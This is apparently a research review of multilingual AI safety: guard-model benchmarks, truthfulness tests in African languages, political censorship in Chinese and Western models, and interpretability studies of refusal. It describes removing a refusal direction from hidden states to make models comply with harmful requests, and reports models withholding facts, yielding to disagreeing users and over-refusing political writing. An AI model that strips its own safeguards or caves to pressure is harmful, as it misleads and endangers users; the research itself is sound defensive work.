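The area measure doesn't show how a guard performs at its default setting. The next table covers the general requests, with the share of harm caught calculated from the published F1 scores and false-alarm rates.

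| Model | Language | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | English | 79% | 12% | 84.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Burmese | 57% | 11% | 69.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | English | 97% | 44% | 84.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Burmese | 97% | 71% | 78.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | English | 30% | 5% | 44.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Burmese | 4% | 0.4% | 8.2 |

In Burmese, Llama Guard misses more harmful requests than Gemma, a general model instructed to act as a guard. Gemma has the higher F1 but flags more harmless requests, and would block 71% of those in this test. It would probably block a smaller share of ordinary messages, since the test requests come from safety datasets and may look more suspicious.

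ShieldGemma 2B barely works as a Burmese filter at its default threshold, which may be part of the problem. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had their best F1 scores when they flagged anything with a harm probability above about 0.1, instead of the usual 0.5. Lowering the threshold requires no extra computation, but a developer needs some labelled local messages to choose a good value.

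The same study tested chatbots with and without Llama Guard blocking requests. With the guard, the share of safe answers rose from 91.5% to 96.8% for Gemma 3 27B and from 85.4% to 95.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Other AI models, including Llama Guard itself, judged the answers, so the gains may be overstated.

Gemma also answered fewer requests, 61.8% instead of 79.2%. Some of this drop is intended rather than over-refusal, because a guard is supposed to block harmful requests, and one with perfect labels would have lowered the figure to 54.6%. When Llama Guard added a warning to Gemma's instructions instead of blocking the request, Gemma answered 69.3% of requests and 94.7% of its answers were safe. A warning may suit a health service better, since the chatbot can still respond to someone in distress.

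### Guards trained for the region

Many of the same researchers then built a guard model for Southeast Asia, described in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026). They trained versions with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters on about 870,000 synthetic examples per language. Gemma-SEA-LION, AI Singapore's general model, generated the requests. A language model scored each example ten times on a five-step scale from safe to harmful, and the average became the label. Native speakers who reviewed a sample rated 8% of it, mostly Burmese examples, as poor in both writing and labelling.

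SEA-Guard 12B beat the other guards on cultural requests and answers. It was also slightly better than Qwen3Guard 8B on general requests, though not on general answers. The comparison leaves out Gemma-SEA-LION, whose score on taboo requests in the earlier study was higher than SEA-Guard's, despite having no guard training. SEA-Guard was clearly better on taboo answers, scoring 73.2 in the regional languages against Gemma-SEA-LION's 63.8. Guard training seems to have helped most with checking the chatbot's answers.

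Shan and Yang (2025) report even higher scores in *SEALGuard*. They adapted SeaLLM, a regional chat model, into guard models of two sizes and tested them in English, Chinese and eight Southeast Asian languages, including Khmer and Lao, which SEA-SafeguardBench lacks. The 7-billion-parameter guard had an F1 score of 98.1, and the 1.5-billion-parameter guard had 97.3. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 58.8% of ordinary harmful requests in English and 49.6% in the other languages.

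The near-perfect scores probably wouldn't hold in real use, because Google Translate produced all the non-English text and the training and test requests came from the same collections. All the harmless requests came from one source and the harmful ones from others, so a model could do well by learning the style of each source. Still, the experiment shows that a small team can train a guard model cheaply, since training took only 14,800 examples and two consumer graphics cards.

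### Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages

There is less evidence for Latin American languages, and it concerns hate speech. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* measured how often guards gave a hateful statement a higher harm score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 0.81 in Spanish and 0.82 in Portuguese, and PolyGuard scored 0.82 in both. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.67 in Spanish and 0.66 in Portuguese. Human annotators scored 0.93 and 0.92. All three guards were tested outside their intended task of checking requests to a chatbot, and may do better at that task.

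None of the guard tests described here covers Quechua or Guarani. *CREST* (2025) is one possible approach for languages with little safety data. Its developers grouped 100 languages by similarity and trained a guard on translated examples in 13 high-resource ones, expecting the training to carry over within each group. A health service would still need to test such a guard with speakers of the language before relying on it.

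### What a guard costs to run

At the common setting of two bytes per parameter, the 270-million-parameter African guard needs about half a gigabyte of memory for its weights. Llama Guard 3 8B needs about 16 gigabytes, Gemma-SEA-LION about 54, and DeepSeek 3.1 more than 1,300. Compression can reduce all of these figures, but even then DeepSeek could not run on an ordinary laptop, as the African guard could. Adding an 8-billion-parameter guard to a chatbot of the same size roughly doubles the memory needed. The guard also has to process every message, and twice as much text if it checks answers too.

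Small guard models are useful only in languages they have learned. Tasawong and colleagues advise against using models with around half a billion parameters for safety, and PolyGuard 0.5B's results support that advice. On general requests it scored 91.3 in English but 56.7 in Burmese, no better than guessing. But the even smaller African guard did well after training on the languages in its test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an F1 of 86.1 for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters on a translated multilingual test, which also suggests that size isn't the main obstacle.

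Paying for a large hosted model avoids the hardware cost, but the provider's safeguards can stop the model from judging harmful content. When Azime and colleagues used hosted models to judge chatbot answers, 71% of Claude Fable 5's judgments on harmful African-language requests failed or were blocked. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate was 36%, compared with 5% in English, and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no failures. A developer could treat every failure as a warning of harm, but Claude also failed on 11% of the harmless African-language requests.

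## Tests of truthfulness in local languages

Truthfulness tests check for several kinds of wrong answers that filters can miss. A model may lack a fact, such as the meaning of a Hausa word. It may repeat a common false belief, such as that dreams predict the future. It may also answer a question correctly in English but wrongly in Amharic. These failures need different remedies. Training on more text in a language can supply missing facts, but it can also supply more myths. A model that answers correctly in English already has the fact and has to learn to use it in Amharic.

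### How TruthfulQA works

TruthfulQA is an English test of whether a model has picked up misconceptions from the text it learned from, whereas an ordinary exam tests what the model knows. Its 817 questions are ones that invite a wrong answer, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. One question is what colours dogs see, and the wrong options include the common belief that they see only black and white.

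In the multiple-choice version, guessing gives a score of about 25%. A model that strongly favors the myths among the wrong options should score lower. A score close to 25% more likely means that the model couldn't understand the question.

Translation weakens this design. A wrong option tests truthfulness only if the misconception behind it is common in the model's training data, and a myth that is common in English may be rare in Yoruba text. The translated question then mostly tests reading comprehension. Some questions also make little sense outside the West, such as what happens if you fly the US flag at night, or what the British slang word "chav" originally stood for. A translated test also leaves out local misconceptions, such as rumours about a vaccination campaign in northern Nigeria.

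### Uhura's results in six African languages

Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024), in *Uhura*, had professional translators put TruthfulQA, along with science questions from exams for children aged about 8 to 13, into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. A model that fails the science questions probably can't read the language well enough for its truthfulness score to mean much.

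These are the percentages of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples. The African figures are averages across the six languages.

| Model | Science, English | Science, African | Truthfulness, English | Truthfulness, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8 | 27.2 | 59.9 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7 | 39.1 | 70.0 | 39.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.0 | 42.9 | 73.6 | 43.5 |
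| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7 | 40.3 | 75.6 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 94.9 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 58.1 |
| o1-preview (closed) | 99.5 | 92.4 | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| Guessing | about 25 | about 25 | about 25 | about 25 |

Llama 3.1 8B was guessing at the science questions in every African language except Swahili, so its low truthfulness score says little about myths. The open models did best in Swahili on both tests, with few exceptions. Their truthfulness scores in each language were:

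| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Northern Sotho | Swahili | Yoruba | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0 | 38.0 | 33.2 | 48.5 | 31.4 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 47.6 | 41.8 | 33.7 | 49.2 | 39.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.7 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 55.5 | 34.3 | 48.3 |

The task format was part of the problem. With five worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 27B's truthfulness score rose from 43.5% to 59.6% in the African languages and from 73.6% to 85.6% in English. But the examples didn't consistently narrow the gap with English, which shrank by four points for Gemma 2 27B, hardly changed for Llama 3.1 70B and grew by about three points for Llama 3.1 8B.

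The truthfulness scores may also be too high. Given five examples in Yoruba, Gemma 2 27B answered 53.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly but only 33.4% of the children's science questions. It probably did better on TruthfulQA because the correct options are easy to spot, not because it can recognize myths in Yoruba. In both of the sample questions that Bayes and colleagues print in full, the right answer is that nothing happens.

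Two adapted models scored closer to what would be expected of a model that repeats falsehoods. AfroLlama scored 35.8% on science in Swahili but only 21.2% on truthfulness, below chance. LLaMAX3, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to 100 languages, averaged 23.8% on truthfulness in the African languages, compared with 33.2% for Meta's own Llama 3 8B. In English, LLaMAX3 scored 40.5% and Meta's model 60.3%. The added languages may not be the cause, since LLaMAX3 also had different instruction training, on an English dataset called Alpaca. A developer who picks an adapted model for its language skills should still check that it hasn't become less truthful.

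The averages also put limits on how often a model's answers contradict each other across languages. Gemma 2 27B answered 73.6% of the questions correctly in English and 49.2% in Swahili. If the questions are the same, it was right in English and wrong in Swahili on between 24% and 51% of them. Matching the answers question by question would give the exact figure, but Bayes and colleagues report only averages. Their printed examples compare GPT-4 in English with o1-preview in Swahili and Amharic, so they don't show how one model's answers differ between languages.

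The open models in these tables date from 2024, and newer ones do better on knowledge tests. Gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% in Yoruba on a general knowledge exam, far above Gemma 2's score on easier science questions. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, gives scores on a multilingual version of that exam. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 83.2%, DeepSeek V3.1 82.2% and gpt-oss 77.7%. But these are averages, which can conceal a low score in one language, and an exam detects missing facts better than it detects myths. It can't show whether Gemma 4 or Qwen 3.5 would reject more falsehoods in Hausa than Gemma 2 did.

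### Insecticide and spaghetti in Hausa

Lemofouet and colleagues cite a Hausa case in which gpt-oss-20b presented toxic products as safe, but in the original paper the model misidentified the products. Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, asked the model in Hausa about the health benefits of *fiya-fiya*, an insecticide, and *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison. The model described the first as moringa, a plant with edible leaves, and the second as a locust, and began to list the locust's nutritional contents per 100 grams.

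In the published examples, the model misinterprets an unfamiliar word and writes confidently about the wrong thing, rather than recognizing a poison and calling it safe. Someone who doesn't know the product could still read the answer as advice to eat it. Ordinary safety training might not help, because an answer about moringa wouldn't need a warning. In a survey of 61 people, 98% identified the two substances as toxic and the rest didn't know them, so the model lacks knowledge that was common among the respondents.

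Other questions had similar results. When Inuwa-Dutse asked when to plant *taliya* (spaghetti) and *alkaki* (a local cake), the model recommended 1 to 15 May for the spaghetti and the second half of June for the cake. It also took the Hausa phrase for bad breath to mean rumours and produced a misleading account of conflict between the Hausa and Fulani. Sunbird's volunteers had also found that Sunflower answered questions about things that don't exist.

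The study can't show how common such errors are. Inuwa-Dutse designed the prompts to lead the model towards a mistake, and asking about an insecticide's benefits already implies that it has some. The paper gives no error rate and no results for the same questions in English, where a model might also accept a false premise. It reports that the failures were fully reproducible but doesn't state the number of runs. It attributes them to "linguistic reward hacking", meaning that training rewarded fluent Hausa more than truth, but the experiment doesn't test this. The simpler explanation is that the model didn't know the word.

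Teaching a model to write better Hausa can make this kind of error harder to notice, because a Hausa speaker may believe a wrong answer written in good Hausa. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) gives examples from Qwen 2.5 7B. The model answered some factual Hausa questions almost entirely in Chinese, which a Hausa speaker can see at once is useless. After further training, some versions gave wrong facts in fluent Hausa. The study labelled one such answer "helpful" even though it named the wrong person.

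### Recent events and users who disagree

Facts also go out of date. AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections* (2025) describes an April 2025 test in which researchers asked five closed chatbots 14 questions, in French and Wolof, about Senegal's November 2024 parliamentary elections. It reports that none of the chatbots could take account of recent political developments and that some gave false information with great confidence. The problem should be at least as bad for downloaded models, because their knowledge stays fixed unless a developer retrains them or connects them to a news source.

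A model can also abandon a correct answer. For a report published in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models on climate science in 13 languages. The best models answered most questions correctly but often abandoned established facts as soon as a user disagreed, according to allAfrica (2026). Tests like Uhura don't detect this because they consist of single questions with no follow-up. A farmer who holds a common misconception is likely to argue with the chatbot, so scores on these tests probably overstate how often farmers end up with the correct answer.

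### Chinese models and state positions

On political questions, a model may have the relevant fact and withhold it. China requires companies to test their models on 2,000 questions before releasing them to the public there, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and a model can meet this threshold by refusing or by staying within official positions.

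*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions, and the other three Chinese models refused between 10% and 60%. Models from outside China refused less than 3%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

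Such an answer could come from censorship or ignorance, but two other findings point towards censorship. The difference between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. According to CEIAS, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found in 2025 that DeepSeek's internal reasoning included sensitive facts that its final answers omitted or reworded.

The language of the question also matters. Pan and Xu found that it affected refusals less than the model's country of origin did, but CEIAS found a larger effect on content. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia, Vietnam, Brazil and Mexico, plus Taiwan. The table shows how often Chinese government messages replaced much of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

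| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Certain topics triggered Chinese positions in the models' answers, whichever country the question was about. When asked how a country treats its political opposition, a model could respond with a statement about non-interference in internal affairs. The models answered questions about food, geography and most economic subjects normally, unless the questions concerned Taiwan. The study measured only whether Chinese positions appeared, so an answer that was wrong about Kenya could still score well. Claude scored the answers, and each model answered each question once per language.

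CEIAS tested only English and Mandarin, so its results don't show how models would respond in Swahili or Indonesian. NIST's evaluation is more useful for Latin America because it includes Spanish. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. At least with that model, Spanish-speaking users may therefore see far fewer of these talking points than Mandarin-speaking users. NIST's scores can't be compared with CEIAS's because the two evaluations used different questions, measures and versions of Kimi.

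The China Media Project questioned Sunflower in Luganda and found that some state positions do carry over into local languages. But Sunflower is built on Qwen, and the language of the question affected Qwen the least in CEIAS's test. Sunflower's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how a Luganda model built on Kimi or GLM would behave.

### Running the weights without the company

Downloading a model doesn't remove its political training. R1dacted, a study that CEIAS cites, ran DeepSeek-R1's weights locally and found censorship in the model itself, not only in DeepSeek's own service. That service may censor further by retracting answers. CEIAS got its own results through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add instructions or use altered versions of the model. The results therefore describe what an OpenRouter customer might see and could differ from what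 the weights alone produce.

Further training can change the answers, but the evidence on how easily is mixed. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reports in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a model distilled from one of DeepSeek's, meaning it was trained on the larger model's outputs. According to DeepSeek's model, there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while according to the distilled one, evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". One corrected answer doesn't show that the rest are sound, so a developer who wants to know has to test the finished model, preferably in the language its users will write in.

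### The same questions for Western models

Western models also change their political answers with the language, though in a different way. For a study in *Nature*, researchers compared models' Chinese and English answers about Chinese leaders and institutions. The Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, according to Fortune (2026). If language made no difference, these figures would be about 50%.

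The likely cause is the training text. According to UC San Diego, one of the universities involved, training data includes material linked to the Chinese state, which can influence what models write. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT described the Uyghurs differently in Simplified characters, standard in mainland China, than in Traditional ones, standard in Taiwan. This can happen even if no government regulates the model's developer.

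The same may happen in other languages. In a further test with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the country's main language than in English. If this holds for Vietnamese or Amharic, a chatbot in either language could favour the government even if its base model came from the United States. The *Nature* figures are for closed models, but open models also learn from web text, so they probably have the same weakness.

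Chatbots' answers about other conflicts can also depend on the language used. Policy Genome put seven questions based on Russian propaganda claims to six chatbots, including DeepSeek, Claude and ChatGPT. The language affected how likely the chatbots were to repeat disinformation (Euronews, 2026). Seven questions are enough to show that this happens but too few to rank the models.

Western models also withhold political material. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in English to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about five places where people can freely criticize the authorities, including Chile, and 34% of requests about five places where the law punishes such criticism, including Thailand and Cambodia.

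Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the freer places and 30% of those about the less free ones. It wrote every flyer requested against Chile's then president, Gabriel Boric, and none against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 7% of requests about the freer places and 35% of the others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59%. The DeepSeek figures are less certain because they match the report's table on Taiwan only if DeepSeek's and Gemini's results are swapped. The two open models, Llama and DeepSeek, ran on Google's or Microsoft's cloud with the added filters turned off, so their refusals probably came from the models themselves.

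This tests whether a model is willing to criticize, rather than whether it is truthful. A model that won't write a flyer about the Thai king might still accurately explain Thailand's laws against insulting him. Willingness and accuracy both matter to someone in Bangkok who wants to take part in politics.

### What the reporting on African politics rests on

The Oversight Board's study tested ten places, none of them in Africa, and all the prompts were in English. In August 2026, African news sites presented its findings as a problem for African politics. *Inconsistent AI Chatbot Responses on African Politics Risk Eroding Trust* (Whitehead, 2026) and ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern* reported warnings from governance experts. The Board's study makes it plausible that models would treat criticism of Uganda's government differently from criticism of Ghana's, but it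 doesn't show that they do.

Faith Mpara, a technology policy specialist, told ITWeb Africa that there is far less text online about Cameroon's Anglophone crisis, the war in Tigray or Nigeria's #EndSARS protests than about comparable Western events. A model with few sources may get basic facts wrong or rely heavily on whichever side published most. Either error could look like political bias even if a lack of text caused it.

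Studies covering Southeast Asia and Latin America show a similar mismatch between the countries they ask about and the languages they use. CEIAS asked about nine countries in the two regions, and the Oversight Board about Thailand, Cambodia and Chile, but neither used Thai, Khmer, Indonesian, Spanish or Portuguese. IndoSafety used Indonesian and Javanese, but its "unsafe" label combines false claims with harmful help, so its overall rates don't measure truthfulness. None of these studies includes a test like Uhura for Quechua or Guarani. As a first check on political questions, researchers could put CEIAS's 40 questions about a single country to four models, and one speaker of the local language could read the 160 answers in a few days.

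## Studies of refusal signals inside the models

Refusal rates can't show whether a model failed to recognize a harmful request or recognized it and answered anyway. A model that doesn't recognize harmful requests in Hausa has to learn more Hausa, while one that does may only need a lower threshold for refusing. Because the weights of open models are public, researchers can look for the cause in a model's internal calculations.

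### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. A number usually means little by itself, but requests with something in common tend to produce similar lists.

To find the refusal direction, researchers record the hidden states for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

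$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state of a group, and $r$ is the refusal direction. If a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (6, 3) for harmful requests and (2, 3) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be their difference, (4, 0). Only the first number separates the groups, so the model treats a request with a high first number as harmful.

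According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that, in English, removing this direction from models' hidden states made them stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

There are two main hypotheses about how models process harmful requests in other languages. One is that models use a single representation of harm across languages, so a harmful request in Thai changes the hidden states much as it would in English. The other is that safety tuning linked refusal mainly to English requests, and a harmful request in Hausa changes the hidden states in a different way that doesn't lead to a refusal. If the first is right, developers can build on the English refusals, but otherwise they have to teach refusals in Hausa almost from scratch.

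### Evidence for a shared direction

The best-known evidence for the first hypothesis comes from Wang and colleagues' *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which compares English with Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction from models in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi families substantially increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages too.

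In three of the models, removing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests also raised compliance to about 90% or more in nearly every language. Adding a direction cut compliance to almost zero in most languages. Because Wang and colleagues changed the hidden states and observed the answers, they could show that the direction causes refusals and isn't just correlated with them.

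At a finer scale, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Who Transfers Safety?* that a very small set of a model's components contributes to refusals both in English and in other languages, including Thai and Afrikaans. Models tend to be less safe in languages that share fewer of these components with English.

The words "safety-aligned" in the title of Wang and colleagues' paper are an important restriction. They mean languages in which a model already refuses reliably, such as Spanish. Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the study, didn't qualify. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, compared with 0% in most other languages. (The Yoruba figures probably include many garbled answers, like the study's figure for Llama.)

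Wang and colleagues argue that, even if the direction is shared, models refuse less outside English because harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in other languages. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are tighter and more distinct. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, far fewer than in Yoruba, so poor separation on this measure can't fully explain the difference in refusals.

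### LoDNA's results in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026). They built LoDNA, a set of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the Do-Not-Answer questions and wrote a second version of each in more natural local phrasing. The researchers then studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

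For each language, they calculated the average harmful state minus the average harmless state, as for English, and measured how much of the result lay along the English refusal direction:

$$\text{signal retained} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In the two-number example, the English direction was (4, 0). If the difference in another language were (1, 3), the top of the fraction would be 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4 and the bottom 4 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 16, so the signal retained would be 25%.

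For Swahili in Llama, the fraction was 4.73/17.32, so Swahili retained 27.3% of the English signal. Some of the loss came from a change of direction, as the Swahili and English differences scored 0.46 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The rest came from a change in size, as the Swahili difference was only about 59% as large as the English one (0.46 × 0.59 ≈ 0.27).

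That was by far the best result. These are the percentages for the literal translations:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

The other eleven pairs all retained less than 10%, and six had negative values. A negative value means that harmful requests in the language lay slightly further towards the harmless end of the English direction than harmless requests did. Local phrasing changed the results by about three percentage points at most.

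Oppong and colleagues conclude that models don't have a universal representation of harm, at least in these languages, and that English safety training transfers only superficially.

### Other explanations for LoDNA's results

The biggest problem is the choice of harmless text. The English examples came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a collection of translated text, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili ones from general instruction datasets. The harmful and harmless groups therefore differ in subject and style as well as in harm, and these differences vary by language. A low percentage for Hausa could mean that the model represents harm differently in Hausa, or only that the harmless Hausa text was of a different kind.

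This could also explain why, within each language, the results for literal and local versions pointed in almost the same direction, scoring at least 0.95 on the same scale. Oppong and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. However, both calculations subtract the same average for harmless text, so if that text was very unlike the questions, the two results would look alike even if the model had understood neither version.

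Poor comprehension is another possible explanation. Native speakers who read the models' answers found repetition, invented text and replies in the wrong language. Qwen answered one Twi question in French and said the question seemed to be in Wolof. It also produced corrupted Amharic script. The researchers acknowledge that heavy tokenization of Amharic may distort their measurements. Many of these answers are deflections, like those Akinode and colleagues counted in TukaBench.

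Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as evidence that a model can understand a harmful request and still not refuse. The main text says Mistral clearly understood the request and replied in coherent Swahili. But the note printed with the example says the model failed to understand the literal version and had limited understanding of the local one.

The main table also covers only layer 16. The signal may be stronger at other layers, and the best layer may differ between languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found such differences in a larger Qwen model. The English refusal signal was easiest to read at layer 30. The signal for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, matched the English one best at around layers 35 to 40, and the signal for Tajik did so at around layers 20 to 25.

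LoDNA's main results describe hidden states and don't show whether the models refused. The paper also roughly estimates how likely a model is to begin with a standard refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "Samahani". The average probability was about 1%, but there is no English figure to compare it with, and a model can refuse in many other words. Hausa had the highest average, at 3.6% for literal translations, despite retaining almost none of the English signal. Swahili's was only 0.2%. Hausa's result suggests that the percentage of signal retained doesn't predict refusals well.

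### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies share no language except English, so their results can both be right. Wang and colleagues mostly tested languages with plenty of text and warned that their findings might not extend to languages with extremely little. Yoruba, the one exception they tested, behaved somewhat as LoDNA would suggest.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the English direction can control refusals in another language, while LoDNA tested whether harmful requests in that language naturally produce the English signal. The direction could control refusals even if harmful requests don't produce the signal. When calculating each language's direction, Wang and colleagues also left out harmful requests that a model was unlikely to refuse, whereas LoDNA doesn't describe such a filter.

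In Ivanova's experiment, both findings held for the same language. At the layer she used, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one, with a similarity score of about −0.01. Yet adding the English direction reduced harmful compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik requests had little reliable effect in any language. A result near zero in LoDNA's table therefore doesn't show that the English refusal mechanism is useless in Hausa.

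Bashkir and Tajik aren't spoken in Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America, and Ivanova tested only one model, using machine-translated requests that she checked through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Still, the experiment tests a general mechanism, and it counts against the idea that refusal is tied to English alone.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides stronger evidence about African and Southeast Asian languages. It extends Wang and colleagues' test to 23 languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Burmese and Khmer, and uses translations of the same harmful and harmless requests in every language, which avoids LoDNA's problem with mismatched harmless text.

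The researchers used ten high-resource languages to calculate one direction in the hidden states, then scored each request by its position along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The hidden states therefore still contained information that helped distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even though the refusal rate fell from 87.9% in the high-resource languages to 43.9% in the six languages with the least text.

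The scores hadn't disappeared, but they had shifted downwards. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5, and that harmful requests in English average 8 and harmless ones 1. If the averages in Khmer are 4 and −2, the two groups are almost as far apart as in English, but the model will answer most of the harmful requests. (The numbers are invented.)

If low scores cause the failures, raising them should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the hidden states and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, they added the shared direction. The share of harmful requests refused rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, while the share of harmless requests refused rose only from about 10% to 13%. The method leaves the weights unchanged and slows the model by at most about 2%, so developers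 who run their own models could use it.

The classifier recognized 83.6% of the harmful Amharic requests sent to Qwen, but the model still didn't refuse many of them. These recognized but unrefused requests made up 52.1% of all the harmful requests. Qwen may write Amharic too poorly to produce a clear refusal. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence, which shows that the model has some information about harm, though that information could be weak or incomplete.

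The data is also flawed because the harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. A classifier could separate them partly by subject or style, without recognizing harm.

### Where the signal weakens

Ifebi and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one, replacing the harmful phrase and keeping the rest similar. They translated the pairs into 17 languages with Google Translate and studied hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of training text.

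In the third tier, which includes Indonesian and Swahili, a simple classifier could still identify harmful requests from the models' hidden states. The models often failed to refuse these requests because the signal didn't reach the level that triggers a refusal. This agrees with Aziz and colleagues' explanation.

In the fourth tier, which includes Yoruba, Zulu, Javanese and Guarani, the harm signal itself was weaker. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than guessing in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues had found a usable signal in Yoruba, but their harmful and harmless requests were easier to tell apart. The closely matched pairs used here are a stricter test, though machine translation may have obscured the few words that made one request in a pair harmful.

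Guarani had the poorest separation of all 18 languages, in all three models. This is rare evidence about an Indigenous language of Latin America. It suggests that strengthening the English refusal signal wouldn't be enough for Guarani speakers, because the model would first have to detect the harmful requests.

Swahili was unusually weak for its tier in all three models, including Llama, the model in which LoDNA found its strongest signal. LoDNA compared Swahili with Hausa, Amharic and Twi, while Ifebi and colleagues compared it with Indonesian, Hindi and Turkish, so Swahili could plausibly fall between the two groups. Even so, LoDNA's 27.3% isn't a good reason to trust Llama's refusals in Swahili.

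### Differences between models

Harm and language are more closely linked inside some models than others. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke hidden states down into smaller features in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their eight languages included Indonesian and Vietnamese but no African ones. In the later layers of Llama and Qwen, features linked to harm overlapped with features that identify the language, while in Gemma the two were mostly separate.

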